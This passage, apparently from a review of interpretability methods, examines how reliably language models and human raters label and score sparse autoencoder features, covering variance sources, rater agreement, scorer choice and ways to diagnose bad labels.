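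The lift and the ICC can disagree. When the explainer changed on Pythia, detection had an ICC of 0.75, but its two top tens shared only one feature (a lift of 2.6). Purity had a lower ICC of 0.48, but its top tens shared six features. Ties may partly explain the low overlap for detection. Detection scores come from yes-or-no answers about ten activating and ten other texts, so they move in steps of 0.05, and the standard deviation across features was also only about 0.05. Many features must have had the same score, which makes their order at the top partly arbitrary.

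### When the corpus should matter

A feature's score should not depend on an arbitrary choice such as the draw, but it should sometimes depend on the corpus, because a feature may respond to something common in the Pile and rare in Wikipedia. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active in the Pile sample, only 190 were also active in the other three corpora.

Feature 7223 got labels about bacteria and diseases on three of the corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation scores were all between 0.69 and 0.88, and the labels may all describe parts of one broad concept. Feature 3070 got a label about products, services and technical processes on the Pile, with a simulation score of 0.81. On Wikipedia it got the label "Disclosures, revelations, or directives", with a score of 0.44. Either the feature has a second meaning, or Wikipedia contains too little of what the feature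 responds to.

Van der Ben and colleagues argue that such differences can't fully explain the poor agreement, because agreement is also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. A cleaner test would also compare two separate samples of the Pile. Any disagreement between those samples would be noise, and only disagreement between corpora beyond that level could reflect the features themselves.

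### Setup compared with SAE architecture

To compare all the sources of variation, the study models each score as a sum of random effects:

$$s_{ijklm}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_k+\delta_l+\epsilon_m$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the other terms are the effects of feature $i$, corpus $j$, draw $k$, explainer $l$ and architecture $m$. The results also include an effect for the paraphrase. Fitting the model gives a variance for each effect, and the table shows the published shares of variance in percent.

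| Score | Model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| | Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| | Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| | Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| | Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

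For every score and both models, the four setup choices together account for far more variance than the architecture does. The exact figures are less certain. The percentages in each row add up to about 100 without including the variance between features, so they are not shares of the total variance. The paper's main text also gives somewhat different percentages.

The comparison with architectures also seems biased towards the setup. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora and from 0.60 to 0.76 across architectures. If the shares of variance reflected only these shifts in the average, they would be similar, but they are 38% for corpora and 2% for architectures. Likewise, paraphrasing accounts for 57% of the variance in fuzzing scores on Apertus, although it barely moved the average. The setup's shares therefore probably include changes in individual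 features' scores. Van der Ben and colleagues could not measure those changes across architectures, because a feature in one SAE has no matched counterpart in another.

The decomposition is good evidence that a single feature's score depends heavily on the labelling setup. It is weaker evidence against comparing the average scores of two SAEs under the same setup, because shifts that affect both equally cancel out.

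The study compares average scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. On Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE scored lower than the standard one on simulation ($d$ = 0.44, the largest effect for that model), but the two scored almost the same on fuzzing. The paper describes all effects on Apertus as small, but its average detection scores, 0.70 for BatchTopK and 0.62 for Matryoshka, imply an effect of about 0.7.

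Even that gap may not come from the architecture. In the explainer experiment, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.62 on detection, apparently with the same corpus, explainer and scorer. Something else, perhaps how the features were selected, must have differed between the two experiments.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition. They also did not run every combination of settings, so the variance shares are approximate.

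### Stable averages and unstable features

These results seem to conflict with the low noise that Chanin found in SAEBench, where the average label score had a standard deviation of only 0.004 across five seeds. But Chanin's score is an average over 1,000 features. If single scores vary independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ scores varies by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}=\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 0.005$$

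Noise of 0.15 per feature, enough to scramble a ranking, would barely change the average. Each of Chanin's seeds also selected different features, so the variation between seeds includes real differences between features. The average would be equally stable whether the ICC was 0 or 1.

Averaging over features removes only independent errors. If a change in the setup raises every score by 0.1, the average rises by 0.1 however many features it includes. Changing the seed in SAEBench leaves the explainer, scorer and prompts unchanged, so it can't reveal such shifts.

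For a reliable score of one feature, researchers can average several draws. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $m$ draws:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_m=\frac{m\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

The detection ICC is 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, so raising it to 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus.

### Changing the scorer

Van der Ben and colleagues used the same scorer throughout, so evidence on how the choice of scorer affects scores has to come from other studies. In 2025, Puri and colleagues had several models rate how clearly sentences express a labelled concept, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. The table shows how often each model agreed with GPT-4o, for each rating GPT-4o gave.

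| Scorer | Not expressed | Partly expressed | Clearly expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 22% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 10% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 15% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 32% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 45% | 79% |

Larger models agreed with GPT-4o more often, but no model agreed with it often on partial matches. Even high agreement on "not expressed" leaves many disagreements, because GPT-4o gave that rating to 243,233 of about 288,000 sentences. GPT-4o mini rated about 16,000 of these differently, almost as many as the 19,716 sentences that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing the concept. GPT-4o's own ratings may also be wrong.

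Newer models don't fully agree with each other either. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that labels what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the labels, and GPT-5.6-Sol rescored those for 250 features from the same evidence. The two models made the same pass-or-fail decision for 87.1% of output labels and 80.4% of descriptions of the connection. These figures include agreement by chance. If both models passed 70% of labels, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.69 and 0.53.

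*C2R* reports that label scores from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini correlated above 0.81 for every training method tested. However, two models from the same developer may share biases, and their scores can correlate highly even if one model is consistently harsher.

In Chen's data, the level of a score can depend considerably on the scorer. Given the same labels and texts for 49 features, Jev produced an average simulation score of 0.33 and Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.19. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.812, but the 70B model reached 0.861 when Chen ran it locally. How a model is run, such as how much its weights are compressed, may therefore matter as much as which model is used.

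The correlation formula can change which scorer looks better. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev beat GPT-4 by ordinary correlation (0.197 against 0.160). GPT-4 was slightly ahead by rank correlation (0.083 against 0.074), but that difference could be due to chance.

### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run a Stability Check before treating a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs. The researchers repeat the labelling and scoring with several versions of one part of the setup, then check that the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-$k$ lift is at least 2. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend varying the draw, because repeating it takes few resources and it often causes the most instability. In the study's own data, no score passes the ICC threshold for draws, but fuzzing passes the lift threshold on both models.

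The paper advises against comparing the labels instead, because their similarity stays high even when scores vary. The similarity measures may be too insensitive. For example, feature 4081 of the Apertus SAE got labels about headings, passive constructions and assembly code on different corpora, yet the labels' average cosine similarity was 0.81.

The lift threshold is very lenient. With 250 features, two runs pass if their top-ten lists share at least one feature, which two random lists do about a third of the time. Averaging over more runs makes passing by chance less likely.

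Whether scores meet an ICC threshold depends on which features are in the sample. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.2 when the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.8 when they have one of 0.20. Adding some features that are very easy to label and some that are nearly impossible to label would therefore raise the ICC without making any score more precise.

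A pass also covers only the part of the setup that varied. To make the rest visible, van der Ben and colleagues ask every paper to report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how they were selected
- the number of draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list omits the scorer, the choice of negatives and the length of the texts, all of which can affect scores. In an experiment by Chen, for example, Jev's simulation scores were 0.084 higher on texts of 17 tokens than on texts of 64.

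Van der Ben and colleagues call passing both thresholds a minimum condition, not a guarantee of validity. A feature that fires on a single word in a random transformer, like those Heap and colleagues found, would probably score high on every draw. Stable scores don't show that a label is right either. Feature 63699 of the Apertus SAE had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82 on all four corpora, but its label was about headings and introductions on the Pile, physical properties on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly code on GitHub. Each label predicted the feature's activations fairly well on its own corpus, but none describes what the feature responds to on the other three.

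## How well human labellers and raters agree

Language models differ as scorers, so researchers check them against people. This only works if the people are reliable, and they do three different jobs. Some write labels, some rate whether a label fits a feature, and some use a label to predict which texts activate the feature. (Intruder detection, covered earlier, needs no label.)

People can agree on one task and disagree on another. Suppose one person labels feature 1,207 "measured amounts" and another labels it "quantities with units". Despite the different wording, their predictions of when the feature activates would nearly always match. Two people may also both rate "measured amounts in instructions" as a good fit, yet disagree about whether the feature activates on "a pinch of salt".

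### Writing labels

McCann reanalysed 722 expert-labelled features from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which traced how groups of features work together to produce a model's behaviour. The features have only 235 different labels between them. McCann calculates that 82% of the features share their label with at least one other feature, and 40% share it with at least nine. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper's totals for the two language models, 470 and 277, don't add up to 722, even after removing the one duplicate it mentions.

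Each feature has only one label in these data, so they show how often experts reused a label but not whether two experts would choose the same one. Even perfect agreement would not prevent reuse. Say two experts label eight features separately. Both write "plural nouns" for the same four features and the same four distinct labels for the rest. Their kappa is 1, but someone who knows only that a feature's label is "plural nouns" still has four candidates. McCann measures how much a label narrows the choice by

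$$I=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ the number with label $a$. In the example, it takes 3 bits to pick out one of eight features, and the labels supply $3-\tfrac48\times 2=2$ of them. For the real data, it takes 9.5 bits and the labels supply 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. "Plural nouns", the label of 101 features, accounts for about a third of the shortfall by itself.

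The experts often knew more than they put in the label. Labels average three words, but 70 features also have notes, and more than half of those notes contain qualifications such as "mainly" or "except". The notes for the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages and particular positions in the sentence. Marks and colleagues were studying how a model chooses between singular and plural verbs, so a short label about grammatical number was probably all they needed, but someone searching for a specific feature needs the notes too.

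McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more, but has not measured this. He and colleagues provide some evidence from 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar decoder directions and measured what share were also in the 10% of all pairs with the most similar labels. If label similarity were unrelated to decoder direction, this share would be about 10%. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels by Claude and 3.7% for labels by their own SAEExplainer. The default labels use broad phrases such as "technical terms related to" for quite different features. A low share doesn't show that labels are correct, since labels that are too narrow also differ from each other.

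### Rating features and labels

In 2024, Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable units of a small language model were. The crowdworkers rated SAE features significantly higher than neurons, and features that took part in circuits higher than randomly chosen ones. The group comparison is useful even if individual ratings are noisy, but it doesn't test whether any particular label fits.

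In the same paper, Marks and colleagues also tested human judgements of features by using them to modify a classifier. They trained the classifier to recognize professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, and a person then removed the features that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The person's judgements were evidently good enough for this purpose, even if a second person might have made different ones.

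For agreement between raters, the most detailed figures come from Liu and colleagues. Two researchers with experience of SAEs judged the labelling agent's descriptions of 40 features. Neither saw the other's answers or the automatic scores. They rated from 1 to 5 how plausible the described connection between a feature's input and output was, with 4 or more counting as a pass. They also classified the relation between input and output:

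- Equivalent, if both express the same concept. One feature responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".
- Shift, if the concepts differ but have a clear connection. Another responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai".
- Break, if there is no clear connection. A third responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

The researchers agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, with a kappa of 0.826, but on only 70.0% of relations, with a kappa of 0.576. With 40 features, the 95% intervals for the kappas are roughly 0.64 to 1 and 0.38 to 0.78, so the difference between them is uncertain.

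It is possible to work out what kind of disagreement they had about relations. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

$$p_e=\frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}=\frac{0.700-0.576}{1-0.576}\approx 0.29$$

If both researchers had used the three categories in the same proportions, $p_e$ would be at least 0.33, so they must have used them differently. With 40 features, the published figures are possible only if one researcher chose the same category in all 12 disagreements. That researcher used it 19 or 20 times overall, and the other used it 7 or 8 times. They seem to have disagreed about how broad that category is rather than made random errors, and a clearer definition might fix this.

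This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that input and output differ in meaning for 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions. A language model made those classifications, with some author review. If the disputed category was Equivalent, a different reviewer could have reached a very different percentage.

The kappa of 0.826 measures agreement on the described connection between input and output, so it also isn't evidence that people agree on whether an ordinary label fits. Liu and colleagues don't give agreement figures for the separate ratings of the input and output descriptions.

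### Predicting activations from a label

In the human test in *C2R*, annotators wrote labels for 30 features and used them to predict which of 15 new texts would activate each feature. GPT-5-mini made the same predictions from a language model's labels. On average, 97.3% of an annotator's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's, but the correlation between their feature scores averaged only 0.74 (0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 for the three annotators). The annotator with the highest match rate, 97.8%, had the middle correlation, 0.74.

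Chance agreement doesn't explain the gap. In the paper's example, the label is about round shapes, and six of the 15 texts contain "round" or "circular". If both raters accept six of the 15 texts, they would agree 52% of the time by chance. After correcting for this, a match rate of 97.3% still gives a kappa of about 0.94.

This is because the features had similar scores. In a hypothetical example with ten features and 15 texts each, the model gets all 15 right for features A to F and 14 right for G to J. A person makes the same predictions on all but four texts, getting one more wrong for each of A and B and one fewer wrong for each of G and H. They match on 146 of 150 predictions, or 97.3%, but their scores correlate at only 0.17 because the person's scores are lower for two features and higher for two others. If the model's scores had run evenly from 15 down to 6, the same four changes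 would leave a correlation of 0.98.

Scores in the human test in *C2R* averaged about 0.92 for the two types of SAE, or roughly 14 correct answers out of 15. Scores differed little between features, which limits what a correlation can show. The test therefore supports using GPT-5-mini to predict activations more strongly than it supports using it to rank features.

The high match rate also implies that people and the model made many of the same mistakes. If GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8% of the 450 texts, it made about 35 errors. An annotator disagreed with it on only about 12 texts, so the annotator must have made at least 23 of the same errors. Replacing the model with a person would not have corrected these. Either the features fire on texts that don't fit any simple description, or the activating examples left out part of what the features respond to.

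He et al. used people to compare labels rather than to check a model scorer. For 50 features per labelling method, three annotators each saw a label and two texts with similar meanings. One text strongly activated the feature and the other didn't activate it at all, and the annotators had to choose the activating one. The table includes Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

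| Labels from | Average correct out of 50 | Share of the way from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 31.00 | 24% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 27% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 49% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 63% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |

SAEExplainer's lead over the default labels is too large to be due to chance, but its lead of three features over Claude could be. When annotators choose between two texts, a strict annotator and a lenient one can give the same answer, because neither has to decide how well a text must fit. But the correct answer was always a text that activated the feature strongly, so the label "dosages of medicines" would get a perfect score on feature 1,207. He et al. report only averages, which don't show whether the annotators agreed on individual features.

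Some labels require expert knowledge. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for 30 features of a medical search model and rated from 1 to 4 how likely each feature was to activate on a given passage. Their average rating had a correlation of 0.81 with the true activations and correctly predicted whether the feature activated for 27 of 30 passages. In all three errors, the feature had activated. However, the features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result doesn't apply to typical features. A single expert would probably do worse, because averaging five ratings cancels out some individual errors.

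### Cheaper ratings from crowdworkers

Many human studies show people only the most strongly activating examples and ask whether a label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, wanted to measure how well a label for a neuron in an image model fits across all inputs. A rater sees a label and 15 images and selects the ones that contain the labelled concept, without knowing how strongly any of them activates the neuron. The score is the correlation between these selections and the neuron's activations.

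At $0.004 per answer, having three people check all 50,000 images for one label would cost $600. A small random sample is cheap but usually useless. If a concept appears in 50 of the images, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none of them.

Their solution is importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Let $\bar a_i$ be the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation is the average of $\bar a_i\bar c_i$ over all images. From a sample $S$, the estimate is

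$$\rho_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of picking image $i$ at random and $q_i$ the probability actually used. An image that is 20 times as likely to be picked counts one twentieth as much. The estimate is most precise if $q_i$ is proportional to the size of $\bar a_i\bar c_i$. Nobody knows $\bar c_i$ in advance, so Oikarinen and colleagues use a rough guess from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. This gave the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth as many images, both in simulations and in a test with real crowdworkers.

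If SigLIP fails to detect a concept in some images, the method will rarely pick those images and will give any it does pick a very large weight, which can make a sample's result misleading. Sampling by activation strength alone doesn't rely on SigLIP. It worked much better than random sampling, though less well than the full method.

The other problem is rater error. Crowdworkers gave wrong answers 13% of the time, even for easy concepts such as "lizard". For a concept in 50 of 50,000 images, one rater per image would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to combine the answers. If $\alpha$ of $m$ raters say yes, each rater has an error rate $\eta$, and $\beta$ is the prior probability that the image contains the concept, the updated probability is

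$$\frac{(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\,\eta^{\,m-\alpha}\,\beta}{(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\,\eta^{\,m-\alpha}\,\beta+\eta^{\alpha}\,(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}\,(1-\beta)}$$

With $\eta=0.13$, it depends heavily on the prior.

| Answers | Prior of 1% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 6% | 87% |
| Two yes | 31% | 98% |
| One yes, one no | 1% | 50% |

Using SigLIP's estimate as the prior for each image cut the number of ratings needed to about a fifth. With the same 1% prior for every image, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote. Most of the reduction therefore comes from adding SigLIP's estimate, and the result is no longer a purely human judgement. The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors, which is false if, for example, none of them can recognize a particular species of bird.

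Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of scoring 1,000 labels from $108,000 to $720, with two raters and 90 images per label. The labels were for 100 neurons in each of two image models, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives average correlations, first with the 1% prior and then with SigLIP's.

| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.24 |
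| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.19 |
| INVERT | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.12 |
| DnD (uses a language model) | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| MAIA (language model agent) | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.15 |

Linear Explanations came first throughout, but the version tested chooses its labels with SigLIP, so SigLIP's prior may favour it. With the 1% prior, it leads the second-best method by only 0.02 to 0.03, and each average has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02.

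The two methods based on language models did no better overall than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus on the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific. They think the methods might do better on SAE features, because they expect those to have fewer meanings than neurons. The ranking may therefore not carry over to SAEs, but the sampling method should, because SAE features also activate rarely, so random samples of text mostly miss them.

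### How rater noise limits agreement with a scorer

If human ratings are noisy, even a perfect automatic scorer will not correlate perfectly with them. Suppose each measurement is a true value plus random error, and its reliability $R$ is the share of its variance that comes from true values. Random errors add to the variance of each measurement but not to the covariance between them, so the observed correlation is

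$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_{\text{human}}\,R_{\text{scorer}}}$$

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities is called correction for attenuation. For example, if the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the scorer has a reliability of 0.8, the highest correlation we can expect is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}$, or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.57 would then correspond to a true correlation of $0.57/0.63$, or about 0.90.

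The figures in Liu and colleagues' study allow a partial correction, for rater noise only. The two researchers' plausibility ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 with each other, and the automatic score had correlations of 0.809 and 0.777 with them, an average of 0.793. If both researchers were equally reliable, 0.865 estimates the reliability of each. A noise-free scorer that measured exactly what their ratings had in common would then have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.865}\approx 0.93$ with each researcher, so the corrected figure is $0.793/0.93\approx 0.85$. This is approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. The automatic score's own reliability is unknown, and allowing for it would raise the figure further.

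The agreement between two people is therefore not an upper limit for a scorer. A good scorer can agree with each person more closely than the two people agree with each other, because only one of the two measurements being compared then contains human noise. In this study, the automatic score matched the researchers' pass-or-fail decisions 95.0% and 92.5% of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other. But with only 40 features, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.809 runs from about 0.67 to 0.90, and the correction does not narrow it.

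Studies that don't report the reliability of their raters are harder to interpret. Paulo and colleagues' best automatic score had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.6, the correlation corrected for rater noise would be 0.89, and most of the apparent disagreement would come from that noise. If their reliability were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.71, and most of the disagreement would come from the scorer.

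Averaging more raters raises the highest expected correlation for a noise-free scorer. By the Spearman-Brown formula from the previous section, the average of five raters with a reliability of 0.5 each has a reliability of 0.83, which raises this limit from 0.71 for a single rater to 0.91.

Neither averaging nor the correction removes errors that raters share. If every rater has seen only drug leaflets, they will all approve the label "dosages of medicines", and their agreement will look like high reliability. A scorer that correctly accepted the recipes would seem wrong.

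### When the expert explanation is wrong

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of circuits, which are groups of model components that together perform a task. GPT-5 then judged whether its explanations matched those that human experts had published in six earlier studies. The agent did fairly well, but some of the mismatches were due to problems with the published explanations.

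For example, an earlier study described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends mainly to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The description may be useful shorthand for what the head does in some contexts, but it is incomplete. Haklay and colleagues also found several heads in another circuit that did not consistently behave as its human researchers had described.

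Expert labels for SAE features can be incomplete in the same way as those for attention heads, as the notes on the "plural nouns" features show. Agreement with experts can also be misleading, because Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorized the published findings for at least one of the six tasks and could guess others from superficial clues. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose an additional test that needs no expert explanations. It checks whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another in the model.

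## Finding which step caused a bad label

A low label score shows that something went wrong, but not which step failed. To find the cause, researchers can change one step, hold the others fixed, and see whether the score moves. They first need to know how much the score varies between identical runs. If two identical runs score 0.60 and 0.70, a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 with a new explainer is not evidence that the old one was at fault.

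### Changing one step at a time

| What changes | What stays the same | Likely fault if the score rises | Possible reasons if it stays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples the explainer reads | Feature, explainer, test texts, scorer | The old examples were unrepresentative | Both sets of examples have the same gap, or the fault is elsewhere |
| Explainer | Feature, examples, test texts, scorer | The old explainer missed a visible pattern | Both explainers miss it, or there is no pattern |
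| Scorer | Feature, label, test texts | The old scorer misapplied the label, or the new one is too lenient | The label is wrong, or both scorers misread it |
| SAE, retrained and matched | Corpus, explainer, scorer | The old SAE had learned a flawed version of the feature | Both SAEs learned the same flaw, or the labelling is at fault |

In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, each new draw of examples for the explainer also changed the scorer's test texts, so a change in score could come from a different label or from an easier test. To find out whether the explainer's examples were at fault, researchers have to score the old and new labels on the same texts, and those texts have to cover everything the feature responds to.

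Comparisons of explainers often change more than the explainer. He and colleagues compared SAEExplainer's labels with Neuronpedia's default labels for the same features, so the SAE can't be responsible for the difference in quality. But SAEExplainer uses a feature's decoder direction instead of activating examples, so its advantage could come from the explainer or from its input.

Letting an explainer revise its own labels can also give a misleading result. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) had an agent revise each label up to four times, then ranked the original and the revisions on seven measures. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revision came first for 79% of 300 features. But if an original label and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance, so this result doesn't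 show that most of the original labels were at fault. With GPT-4o mini, a revision came first for only 64% of 1,600 features.

The agent also wrote a separate set of 24 test texts from each label. This favours narrow labels, because the texts meant to activate the feature include only what the label covers. Individual cases are more convincing. One original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text was in informal French, and they all ranked above the original.

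The scorer is the easiest step to change on its own, since the label and the texts stay the same. But if two scorers disagree, the scores don't show which one is right, so someone has to read the texts they scored differently.

Retraining the SAE is the hardest change to interpret. Matched features fire on partly different texts, so the examples change along with the SAE. Song and colleagues found that closely matched features get similar but not identical labels. To tell whether the SAEs cause the remaining differences, we would also need to know how similar two labels are when they are written for the same feature from different draws of examples. The comparison also excludes features without a match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, features that rarely reappear after retraining had lower label scores than stable ones, so the excluded features include many of those most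 likely to cause bad labels.

### When two causes interact

Changing one step at a time can fail to find the cause of a bad label when two steps cause it together. Suppose the test for feature 1,207 has 200 texts. Sixty come from leaflets, 40 from recipes, and 100 don't activate the feature, including 40 that contain numbers. The table shows the label each explainer writes and the score a perfect scorer gives it.

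| | Examples from leaflets only | Examples from leaflets and recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak explainer | "dosages of medicines", 0.80 | "numbers", 0.80 |
| Strong explainer | "dosages of medicines", 0.80 | "measured amounts in instructions", 1.00 |

The label "dosages of medicines" is wrong for the 40 recipes, and "numbers" is wrong for the 40 unrelated texts that contain numbers. If a researcher starts with the weak explainer and the leaflets, neither a better explainer alone nor better examples alone will change the score. The feature is sound, and making both changes together would raise the score to 1.00, but a researcher who tried them only separately would naturally blame the feature.

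### Crossing explainers with scorers

A crossed design avoids this problem by having each explainer label every feature and each scorer score every label on the same texts. Here are invented results for one feature.

| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Explainer 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Explainer 3 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Every scorer gives explainer 3's label a low score, so that label is probably bad. Scorer 3 gives every label a lower score than the other scorers do. If it also does this for other features, it scores low in general; otherwise, the problem is specific to this feature. If all nine scores had been low, the most likely causes would be the feature or the examples, and distinguishing between them would require varying the examples too.

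With many features, researchers can estimate how much each source contributes. The method comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 to study several sources of measurement error at once. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to ratings by language models. Adapted to labels, the reliability of a feature's average score over $n_e$ explainers and $n_s$ scorers is

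$$R=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{fe}^2}{n_e}+\dfrac{\sigma_{fs}^2}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma_{\varepsilon}^2}{n_e\,n_s}}$$

The feature variance $\sigma_f^2$ measures stable differences between features. The feature-by-explainer variance $\sigma_{fe}^2$ is large if explainers do well on different features, for example if one is good with code and another with legal text. The feature-by-scorer variance $\sigma_{fs}^2$ is the equivalent for scorers. The residual $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ contains random noise and any effect that depends on a particular combination of feature, explainer and scorer.

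This example uses invented variances of 0.04 for features, 0.01 for feature-by-explainer, 0.01 for feature-by-scorer and 0.04 for the residual. With one explainer and one scorer, reliability is $0.04/0.10$, or 0.40. With three of each, the denominator falls to $0.04+0.0033+0.0033+0.0044$, and reliability rises to about 0.78.

| Explainers | Scorers | Scores per feature | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
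| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 0.94 |

Nine scores are more reliable if they come from three explainers and three scorers than from one explainer and nine scorers. Running one explainer and one scorer nine times would give a reliability of at most 0.62, because repetition reduces only random noise. Kishore shows the same effect in simulated ratings. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94), but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when other prompts and models were treated as equally acceptable.

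The formula applies when researchers rank features. If they instead keep every feature that scores above 0.8, a harsh scorer changes which features they keep even if the ranking stays the same, so constant differences between explainers and between scorers also count as error. These differences are hard to estimate from a small panel. With three models, Kishore's estimate of the variance in harshness was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interactions with individual items are easier to estimate because every item adds information about them.

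Real data show that the choice of judge can matter a great deal. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall average, and disagreement about particular responses added 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. These shares may not carry over to labels, because judging safety is a different task. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scorer, so their data can't show how much the choice of scorer matters for labels.

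High reliability means only that the scores are consistent. If all the explainers and scorers share an error, the formula counts it as a real difference between features. If half of the 0.04 in the example came from a shared error, reliability would still be 0.78, but only 39% of the variance in the average scores would reflect how good the labels are. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making all the models reward longer answers. The ratings passed every check of reliability and of agreement with human raters, and only a direct test for the effect of length revealed the error.

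### DECODE: three stages and five categories

DECODE, which Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, combines several explainers and several scores with human inspection. They tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature has three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each label has a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score, for a total of nine scores per feature. The design crosses explainers with scoring methods rather than with different scorers, because Llama did all the scoring that required a language model. Llama also wrote one of the three labels. The other two came from Neuronpedia, where the explainers had received different inputs, so the labels could disagree because of the examples as well as the explainers.

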